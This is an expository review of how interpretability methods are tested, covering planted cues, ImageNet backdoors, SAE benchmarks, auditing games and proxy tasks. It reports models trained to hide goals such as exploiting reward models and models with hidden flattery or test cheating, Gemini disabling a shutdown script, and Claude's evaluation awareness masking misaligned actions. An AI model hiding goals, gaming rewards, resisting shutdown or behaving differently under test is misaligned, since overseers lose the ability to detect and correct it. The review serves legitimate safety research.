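In a planted test, researchers build a feature, rule or goal into the data or the network, confirm that the network uses it, and see whether an interpretability method finds it. Tools like activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs have helped more with planted behaviours than with natural ones.

### Why the network has to use the planted feature

The confirmation is necessary because networks often, but not always, learn a cue that predicts the label. Yang and Kim trained ten networks to recognize ten kinds of scene for a benchmark called BAM (*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, 2019). They pasted a dog into every training picture of a bamboo forest and, depending on the network, into every picture of up to nine other kinds of scene. They tested each network on bamboo forests with and without the dog. The table shows four of the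 ten networks.

| Kinds of scene with a dog in training | Accuracy with the dog | Accuracy without the dog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 78% |
| 6 | 95% | 81% |
| 7 | 92% | 93% |
| 10 | 95% | 93% |

When seven of the ten kinds of scene had a dog, the dog was still a useful clue because it ruled out the other three. But removing it didn't lower the network's accuracy, so the network apparently relied on the forest. Without this check, a saliency map that ignored the dog would have seemed wrong when it was probably right.

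Zhou, Booth and colleagues found a mistaken assumption in an earlier benchmark of dog and bird pictures (*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, 2021). Its designers had given each animal its own background and assumed that a correct saliency map would mark only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same pictures and found that it did well with the animal alone, the background alone, or both, so a map that marked the animal could have been correct.

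### Cues planted in images and text

In BAM's main test, Yang and Kim pasted objects from ten classes into scenes from ten classes, which gave 100,000 pictures. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The object network got 93.1% right when they replaced the scene with grey, but only 9.7% when they removed the object. The scene network showed the opposite pattern. Since the object clearly matters more to one network than to the other, they could score a method by

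contrast = (average score of the object's pixels for the object network) − (the same for the scene network)

A map that scores every pixel zero gets a contrast of zero, so a method can't do well by marking nothing. Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the saliency methods. TCAV, which measures how much a user-chosen concept affects a class, did slightly better. Guided Backprop's maps changed very little when Yang and Kim varied how much the dog mattered.

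The plain gradient had a low contrast, but it was among the best on two other measures. One was how often a method scored the pasted object lower than the scene pixels it covered, as we would expect for the scene network. The other used a dog-like patch that Yang and Kim had optimized to leave the network's output almost unchanged. Most methods changed their scores for that region by more than 10% in over 80% of pictures, which Yang and Kim count as an error. The ground truth is less certain here, because the optimized patch may supply the same evidence as the pixels it altered. The network would then be using the patch even though the output stayed the same.

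Zhou and colleagues found a way to force a network to use the cue. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add a cue, such as a watermark, that depends on the new label. With two classes, a network that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the new labels are random, so nothing in the original picture predicts them. On a test set of 200 pictures, a network would have less than a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of reaching 95% accuracy without the cue.

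Researchers trained 100 networks to distinguish similar species of bird, planting one of five cues, such as a watermark, blurring or a shift in hue, in each network's training pictures. Seventy networks classified more than 95% of pictures correctly. For these, nearly all of a saliency map's score should fall in the area where the cue could appear, but none of the five saliency methods achieved this consistently. The best, SHAP, put an average of 69% of its score there when the area covered 40% of the picture, compared with 40% for a random map. The methods were also often worse at showing that a network had relied on the absence of a watermark than on its presence, so a user could easily misunderstand why a picture without one got its label.

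Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They assigned random labels and changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The networks classified over 97% of reviews correctly, so they must have used the articles. But the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 10.3% of the attention weight on average over 11 training runs. The networks may have picked up the information through nearby words, because they mix each word with its neighbours before computing the weights. Even so, someone who used the weights to find the important words would have missed the articles.

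In these tests the researcher knows where to look, but Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the more realistic case where the user doesn't, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training pictures, including X-rays of hands and knees. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added the cue to pictures the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They counted a network as reliant if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

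Saliency maps and TCAV could detect the cue when the user knew about it and could see it, as with the tag, but they did worse with the blur. When the user didn't know about the cue and had only ordinary pictures, no method could reliably distinguish a network that used the cue from a normal one. Saliency maps also marked cues that the normal network didn't use.

The failure on ordinary pictures shows that even a faithful map may not reveal a bad classifier unless the user happens to choose the right picture. If an X-ray has no hospital tag, a faithful map has no tag to mark, so the failure doesn't show that the maps were unfaithful.

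Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for deployment. None of the methods helped participants detect the problem if they hadn't been warned about possible cues. Among those who had been warned, only TCAV helped, and only with visible cues. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a paper from the same year, proposes a different way to compare explanations from reliant and normal networks, and argues that some methods may detect unknown cues after all.

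### Backdoors as targets

A backdoor, or trojan, makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever the input contains a trigger. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 of them in an ImageNet classifier by fine-tuning it on data with a few altered or relabeled pictures. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as wood grain. The other four were natural objects, such as a fork, which was supposed to produce the answer "cicada" wherever it appeared in the picture.

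The patches and styles changed the model's answer on 82% to 100% of test images, but the natural objects, such as the fork, did so on only 31% to 43%. Missing the fork is therefore weaker evidence against a method, because the fork usually doesn't change the answer.

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 saliency methods on pictures that already contained a trigger patch, and measured how well each method's map matched the patch's location. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector. The test was easier than a real search for an unknown backdoor, where the searcher wouldn't normally have pictures of the trigger.

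Casper and colleagues then tested seven methods that don't need such pictures, because they generate images that make the network give the target answer. Human participants tried to identify the trigger from these images. The method that did best on average adjusts the output of an image generator until the resulting patch fools the network. They conclude that these methods achieve more than saliency maps with less information, but still have much room for improvement. A low score could also mean that the generated image was accurate but hard for people to recognize.

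### Known computations and known directions

To test methods that find circuits, researchers need to know the whole computation. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programming language allows only operations that a transformer can carry out. The compiler gives each variable in the program its own directions in the residual stream. It builds attention heads for the steps that combine information from different tokens, and MLP layers for the others. The weights are not trained, so the program completely describes what the network computes.

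InterpBench, from 2024, produces somewhat more natural networks by training them to follow a known algorithm. Its designers assign each step of the algorithm to a component of the network. Training then rewards three things:

- The network gives the right answer.
- When the researcher patches a component that has a step assigned to it, the output changes as the algorithm predicts.
- When the researcher patches any other component, the output stays the same.

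This builds the confirmation into the training, but the answer key still takes some care to use. Geng and colleagues ranked circuits on ten of these networks and had to convert InterpBench's lists of components into lists of connections. They found that copying the connections in the benchmark's diagrams could leave out part of the computation.

SAEs need a different kind of answer key, namely the true feature directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in a space of 768 dimensions. Each activation is

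x = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is how strongly that feature is active (zero for most features), and b is a constant vector. On average, 34 features are active at once. There are far more directions than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap.

To make the features behave like concepts in language, the designers arranged 10,880 of them in 128 trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is. For example, "golden retriever" might require "dog", which requires "animal". Features with the same parent exclude each other, just as one animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Some features are much more common than others, and additional correlations make certain features tend to occur together.

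Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained five kinds of SAE, each with 4,096 directions, and matched every SAE direction to the true feature closest to it. They scored how well each SAE direction detected its feature with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here precision is how often the feature is present when the SAE direction is active, and recall is how often the direction is active when the feature is present. The Matryoshka SAE performed best, with an F1 of about 0.88, even though it reconstructed the activations relatively poorly.

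The matching pursuit SAE, which chooses its active directions one at a time, had the best reconstruction but did poorly at finding the features. When the researchers made the true directions overlap more, its reconstruction improved while its match with the features got worse. It had apparently learned to exploit accidental overlaps between directions. On a real language model, a researcher would have seen only the better reconstruction. (Chanin later used the same data to audit SAE scores, and Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar test on a smaller set of features.)

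The benchmark constructs its activations from these features, and there is no network that computes an output from them. It can therefore test whether an SAE finds the directions that make up an activation, but not whether a method finds the directions that affect an output.

### Language models with hidden goals and secrets

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a language model to have a hidden goal, and others try to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models that score answers during training, and not to reveal that this was its goal. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not.

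The successful teams used SAEs, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal itself. Because they had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed. Four teams are also too few for a reliable comparison, and people who know the answer can't play the game again.

Later benchmarks use a language model as the auditor, which makes repeated trials possible. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep three kinds of secret: a word, an encoded instruction in the prompt, or the user's gender. To confirm that the models used their secrets, the researchers gave them tasks that required the information. The models did about as well as versions without this training that had been told the secret.

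The auditor then saw the model's answers, with or without a tool's output. Information from SAEs and from the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into likely next words, generally helped the auditor guess the secret. As a control, the researchers extracted the same kind of information from the model before it had learned a secret. That information mostly didn't help, so the tools were detecting something that the secret-keeping training had added.

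But a much simpler technique, prefilling, worked better when the auditor asked for the secret directly. The researcher writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Prefilling methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. They did much worse on the secret word, where the other tools also largely failed.

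*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers also trained every model not to confess, using either a gentler or a stricter method. They confirmed that each model still showed its hidden behaviour more often than the original Llama did.

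The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any described the hidden behaviour. The table shows the average over all 56 models, with 16 attempts on each.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
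| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use activations. They helped only when a second language model wrote a wide range of prompts for them, so much of the benefit came from that variety. Steering toward honesty made the agent worse, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

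Tools that read or change activations helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the gentler training against confession, but lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points on models with the stricter training. For the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, no tool of any kind improved on chatting by more than 2.1 points.

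One of the best results for SAEs involved a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. But it succeeded in 14 attempts with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the prompting tools. This was one of the 12 models that the researchers had used to develop their tools, so the improvement from 1 to 8 may overstate how much SAEs help.

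A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that a tool gave false information. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE identified features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between the tool and the agent. Their benchmark measures whether a particular agent can use a tool's output, and a better agent might change the ranking. The agent could also name a common fault, such as flattery, by luck in one of its ten guesses. Testing an agent that had to guess without contacting the model would show how often this happens.

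### Planted features that are too easy to find

A method that finds a planted feature may not find a natural one, because planting can leave traces that ordinary training doesn't. The best evidence comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models that other researchers had fine-tuned, or that they had fine-tuned themselves, on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through each model and its original version, and computed

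difference at position j = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

for each of the first five tokens. Although the texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, these differences revealed its subject. When the researchers steered one model with its difference vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced something like a cake recipe.

They then gave this information to an agent based on GPT-5 and allowed it five exchanges with the models. It identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges. The traces were minimal or absent after broader fine-tuning of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot, so the method might not reveal much about a model with ordinary training. Treating this test as an ordinary benchmark could therefore overstate the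 advantage of reading activations over asking questions.

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by always favoring baking-related text, whatever the input. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agents could usually identify no more than the broad subject. However, one small model also learned the false facts less well when the extra texts were added. A planted feature can therefore become harder to find because the model has learned it less well, which is another reason to check that the model still uses it.

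Cywiński and colleagues ran into the same problem. In an earlier draft, they trained the secret-word and user-gender models without any unrelated conversations, which made the tools that read activations unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. For the final version, they added ten times as many unrelated samples as samples that introduced the secret. The problem may also help explain why the AuditBench models that learned from documents were easier to audit, since half of the training conversations for the other models were ordinary chat.

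Backdoors are unusually easy targets too, because networks tend to learn the link between trigger and answer very strongly. Compiled networks are even less natural. Tracr gives each variable its own directions, whereas in trained networks many features often seem to share dimensions. InterpBench's networks are trained, but their training rewards keeping each step in its assigned place, which ordinary training doesn't do.

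SynthSAEBench assumes the theory behind SAEs, because its designers built the activations as sums of a few fixed directions. If real networks represent some concepts along curves or in other shapes, an SAE could do well on the benchmark and still miss those concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this. They add that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly those features are correlated, so they had to guess these settings.

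### When failing an easy test is informative

Yang and Kim accept that success on BAM doesn't guarantee success on natural pictures. They defend the benchmark because a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. Failing a lax test was informative for the same reason in the earlier example with 1,000 methods. If a saliency map doesn't highlight a watermark that the network must be using, there is little reason to trust it to highlight a subtler cue in a medical scan.

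The defence depends on a correct answer key. In the study by Miller and colleagues, the three circuit-finding algorithms appeared to fail on a compiled network only because their ablation didn't match the one used for the key. The defence also requires the test to be easier than the real task in the ways that matter. Zhou and colleagues tested attention on beer reviews with a cue spread over many common words, but a natural cue might be a single striking word that attracts attention more easily.

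Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the strongest use of the argument with SynthSAEBench, where the features are simple directions but no SAE recovers them perfectly. Defenders of SAEs therefore can't explain these results by saying that the features may not be simple directions, as they can when SAEs do badly on a language model. Logistic regression, trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features, reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the same activations, so a linear method can read these features almost perfectly even if they overlap or correlate more than real ones do. The SAEs' lower scores must therefore come from the difficulty of learning the features without labels, not from a lack of information in the activations.

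## Proxy tasks as measures of practical progress

Planted features let researchers check a method against known answers, but only in networks that someone has altered or built for the purpose. Researchers can instead test whether a method helps with a job that matters. The proxy task then stands in for the method's future usefulness rather than for how faithfully it describes the network. The best-known argument for this approach is Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda's team published in December 2025. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, and was disappointed by the progress that it and others had made.

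### A goal, a proxy task and the simplest method

The team ultimately wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to turn out well. Nobody can test that directly, so the team tells researchers to pick a "North Star", a more tractable goal on the way there, such as stopping models from acting differently when people test them. This goal mostly concerns future models, so researchers also need a proxy task they can try now. For example, they can take a current model that acts differently under test and see whether a method removes the difference.

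To judge a proxy task, researchers should ask whether success on it would make them believe they had made progress toward the North Star. If not, they need a different task. The task can still be about understanding. An auditing game qualifies, and so does predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving its user. (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran a test much like the second one, and none of their tools helped.)

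The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first: prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering. It followed this advice when Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being shut down. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after the researchers asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied, so they ended the investigation without examining any activations. Their explanation predicted Gemini's behaviour well but may not apply to other models, since another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the same clarification.

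Comparing a method with a simpler one serves a different purpose from comparing it with a control baseline. If a steering vector beats random vectors, its direction probably matters, but it could still do no better than a well-written prompt. If it beats the prompt too, it may be worth the trouble of finding.

Google DeepMind warns that researchers can overfit to a proxy. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect benchmark score and still miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal, test on different kinds of data, and change the task when it stops tracking the goal. This advice is sensible, but the team doesn't explain how researchers would notice the divergence. They would need examples of strategic deception identified in some other way to expose the bad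 lie detector, and they don't have such examples.

### What the team learned from its SAE research

The team's own example of a bad measure is reconstruction error. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, initially trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active directions. A perfect reconstruction would have been impressive, but nobody knew what a smaller error would let researchers do. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he didn't learn much in the first half of that year. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by researchers who compared SAE probes with plain ones, also concludes that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

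The team then tried a task that was not specific to SAEs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported an attempt to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (text designed to get a model to break its rules). They expected a probe that used only a few SAE directions to rely on the relevant concepts and ignore accidental patterns in the training data, and therefore to do better than an ordinary linear probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

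They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and kept another 1,014 for validation. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and put other harmful text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that hadn't appeared in training.

The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single SAE direction couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 directions, SAE probes did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on the new prompts than probes on the original activations, so the SAE seems to have discarded some of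 the relevant information.

SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the best directions for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers fixed this and similar problems before the final comparison. They point out that these fixes slightly favoured the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts.

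The team lowered the priority of basic SAE research in response to this project and to other groups' negative results on probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). It still considers SAEs useful for finding things that researchers didn't know to look for.

Marks, who worked on the auditing game at Anthropic, thinks the probing experiment is weaker evidence about SAEs than the team suggested. Even an SAE that perfectly separated a model's activations into understandable concepts might not produce probes that generalize much better. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts. Smith and colleagues largely concede this, and say they are now more confused about whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe.

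The team's test for a good proxy asks what success would mean, but researchers also need to know what failure would mean. Suppose a good SAE has a 0.4 chance of beating a linear probe on some task and a poor one has a 0.05 chance. (These numbers are made up.) Starting from even odds that the SAE is good, a win raises the probability to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05) ≈ 0.89

while a loss lowers it only to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.95) ≈ 0.39

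Three losses on independent tasks would lower it to about 0.20. The team gives roughly this reasoning, saying that no single failure was decisive but that a major advance should have beaten simple methods more easily. The tasks weren't really independent, since many involved similar SAEs and probes, but the losses are still good evidence about where to spend research time.

### Steering Claude against evaluation awareness

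The team's leading example of a successful proxy task is Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave it 100 prompts that tempted it to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. It did nothing misaligned on any of them, but more than 80% of the time it said that the situation looked like a test, so this result might not have predicted how it would behave in real use.

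Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers tried 14 vectors for steering the model away from awareness that it was being tested. Ten were SAE directions with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four were differences between the activations for two short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Subtracting any of the 14 made Claude mention testing less often. With the most effective vectors, the rate of misaligned actions rose from 0% to 8–9%. With most of the others, it rose to between 1% and 5% or stayed at zero.

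Google DeepMind describes this as revealing that Claude was misaligned about 8% of the time, but the figure is better described as the largest effect that any of the 14 vectors had on one set of prompts. Eight misaligned responses out of 100 would be compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15% for that vector, and picking the highest of 14 results tends to exaggerate the effect. The figure also doesn't estimate how often Claude misbehaves in ordinary use, because the prompts were designed to elicit misbehavior.

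The effect also depended heavily on the scenario. On 50 prompts that gave Claude a chance to sabotage research, steering raised the number of misaligned actions from zero to one or a few. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. For comparison, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the original prompts and more than 40% of the sabotage prompts.

The researchers considered several other explanations for the increase:

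| Possible explanation | Relevant evidence | How far it rules this out |
|---|---|---|
| Any strong push makes Claude misbehave | Ten random SAE directions caused no misaligned actions | Mostly, for the SAE directions |
| The vectors also contain something about ethics | The paired prompts and SAE labels don't mention good or bad behaviour | Partly |
| Steering damages Claude's reasoning | The researchers excluded garbled responses | Partly, since subtler damage could remain |
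| Awareness matters only when someone steers the model | In an earlier version of Claude, four of the SAE directions weakly predicted misbehaviour without steering | Partly |

The random directions had the same length as the SAE vectors, but the four vectors from paired prompts kept their own relative lengths, so the random directions are not an exact control for those four. This matters because Google DeepMind says the best method was a vector from a single pair of prompts, and treats the result as another case where SAEs failed to beat a simpler method. In a separate set of automated audits, Anthropic found that one SAE direction and one vector from paired prompts each increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The researchers had also set the steering strengths by trial and error. The example is good evidence that a simple method can work, but weak evidence that it outperforms SAEs.

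The financial crime scenarios offer some evidence against the second explanation in the table. If the vectors had made Claude less ethical, we might have expected it to behave worse there too. But those scenarios may have been less tempting. A more direct test would use situations that Claude already treats as real. Removing evaluation awareness should make little difference there, but making Claude less ethical should still worsen its behavior.

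Researchers can also check the method on models whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trains models to act differently when they think someone is evaluating them. Researchers can then see whether steering restores the behaviour the models were trained to show the rest of the time. Like other planted behaviours, this one may be easier to reverse than one that arose in ordinary training.

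### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues reply directly to the pragmatic view. They sort claims about a network into three levels, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Level | Question | What the evidence doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | That this layer computes refusal |
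| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | That this is the refusal mechanism, or that the change will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | That the same change would work on other prompts |

Evidence at one level doesn't by itself support a claim at a higher level. Probes usually give evidence at a lower level than steering and patching do.

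The line between the second and third levels is less clear for neural networks than for medicine. A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Rerunning the network this way seems to answer at least some counterfactual questions directly. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when patching gives the counterfactual answer as an open problem. More importantly, they argue that a successful intervention on one component doesn't rule out other components that could produce the same behaviour.

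They argue similarly that success on a proxy task supports a claim about the real goal only if it rules out other explanations that would also produce success on the proxy but failure on the goal. For example, the lie detector that catches admissions could score well on its benchmark either because it detects deception or because it detects the words "I should lie". Only the ability to detect deception would help with a model that lies more carefully.

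As evidence, they cite the failure of SAE probes under distribution shift, which they argue was predictable because the training data never determined which features should generalize. But the ordinary linear probes in the experiment by Smith and colleagues had no such guarantee either, and they generalized almost perfectly. A method can therefore generalize even if no one has ruled out the alternatives in advance. The researchers also discovered the SAE probes' weakness by trying a proxy task, as the pragmatic approach recommends.

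Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often researchers claim more than their evidence supports. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to extract 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and assign one level to each claim's method and another to its wording. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) had wording that could suggest a higher level than the method reached. The gap was one level for 76 of these, as when a paper describes a patching result as "the circuit". The gap was two levels for the other 23, as when a paper claims from a successful probe that the model "encodes" something.

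The exact share depends on how strictly we read the wording, and it falls to 47.0% if we excuse 12 claims that may just follow the field's conventions. The coding rules put "encodes", and even hedged wording such as "may encode", at the highest level, although many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can find the information. When seven language models classified the claims, their agreement on the size of the gap (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56) was lower than researchers usually accept even for tentative conclusions. Joshi and colleagues say the count measures how readers could misunderstand the claims, not how many findings are wrong. "About half" seems a fair rough measure of that risk.

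The average share of such claims was lower in applied papers (35%) than in papers on circuit discovery (64%). Although there were only seven applied papers, this is some support for the pragmatic approach, since a researcher who reports that a monitor worked has less reason to make claims about mechanisms.

### When a working tool is enough

A working tool is usually enough when people can keep checking it where they use it. Suppose a company uses a linear probe to detect harmful requests. Each week, its staff could label a random sample of requests, including ones the probe didn't flag, and count the harmful ones it missed. If a new jailbreak defeats the probe, they can retrain it. They don't need to know what the probe responds to, as long as a week of missed requests doesn't do too much harm.

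The steering experiment on Claude is different because the right response depends on why steering worked. If the vectors removed Claude's awareness of being tested, the original score of zero was too reassuring. If they added a tendency to misbehave, the original score might have been right. The same 8% could support opposite conclusions about Claude's safety, so Anthropic's researchers had to look for evidence of which explanation was correct. They didn't have to reverse-engineer Claude to do this, and they say they still don't understand the underlying mechanism.

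People also need to know more when they can't test the tool on its real target. Nanda's team hopes that methods that succeed on today's models will also work on future ones. Repeating the task on each new model is a reasonable check if failures are visible, but it is much less reassuring if a model hides its behaviour, because a method that fails on that model could give the same results as one that works on a well-behaved model.

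Marks gives another case where a description has to be roughly right. Suppose a classifier guesses people's professions from short biographies but relies partly on gender. Nobody has labeled data that separates the two, so an ordinary probe for gender would be hard to train. With an SAE, a person can read descriptions of the directions the classifier uses and switch off those that seem to be about gender. This works only if the descriptions are accurate enough. Marks and his colleagues had some success with the method, but it later turned out that deleting gendered words also worked well. He concludes that the task was easier than he had thought, though he still expects interpretability to help when no such shortcut exists.

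Judging every project by its results on a task can also undervalue research that teaches us something about networks but may not beat a simple baseline for years. People can seldom predict which basic discoveries will become useful. Google DeepMind leaves room for curiosity-driven research, but recommends limiting the first stage to about two weeks and then looking for a task that confirms the findings. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years. Someone who expects AGI to take much longer could reasonably accept more research without an immediate test.

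### Whether proxies predict people's decisions

The pragmatic case depends on the proxy predicting success at the real goal. Nobody can check this yet for future AI systems, but researchers have checked it for explanations meant to help people make decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues ran two online experiments and an in-person think-aloud study. They compared how well people predict an AI's answer from its explanation, a common proxy, with how well people make the decision themselves with the AI's help. In the real task, participants decided whether more than 30% of a meal was fat, and the AI suggested yes or no.

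Results on the proxy task did not predict how well people made the decisions. Neither did people's ratings of how much they trusted or preferred a system while making them. A researcher who used either measure to choose between explanations could therefore have picked the less helpful one.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the AI judges 80 of 100 meals correctly. One kind of explanation makes its answer obvious, so people predict it every time and then accept it. They score 100% on the proxy task but get 80% of the decisions right. Another kind is harder to follow, so people predict the AI's answer only 90% of the time, but it helps them notice the AI's mistakes. If they accept 78 of its 80 correct answers and reject 12 of its 20 wrong ones, they get 90% of the decisions right. The second kind scores lower on the proxy task but leads to better decisions, because the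 proxy task doesn't measure whether people know when to disagree with the AI.

AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a later experiment that tested explanations on professional fraud analysts doing their actual jobs. The analysts used three popular methods, LIME, SHAP and Tree Interpreter. None improved their decisions compared with the baseline, though the explanations may still have been faithful to the model.

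The experiment was difficult to organize because the analysts had to take time away from their regular work, which shows why researchers keep returning to proxies. For their next project, on helping conference organizers match papers with reviewers, the same researchers started with proxy tasks and stand-in users, AIhub reports. They worked with an expert on peer review to design these, which should make the tasks more realistic, but only a trial with the people who assign reviewers could show whether the results carry over.
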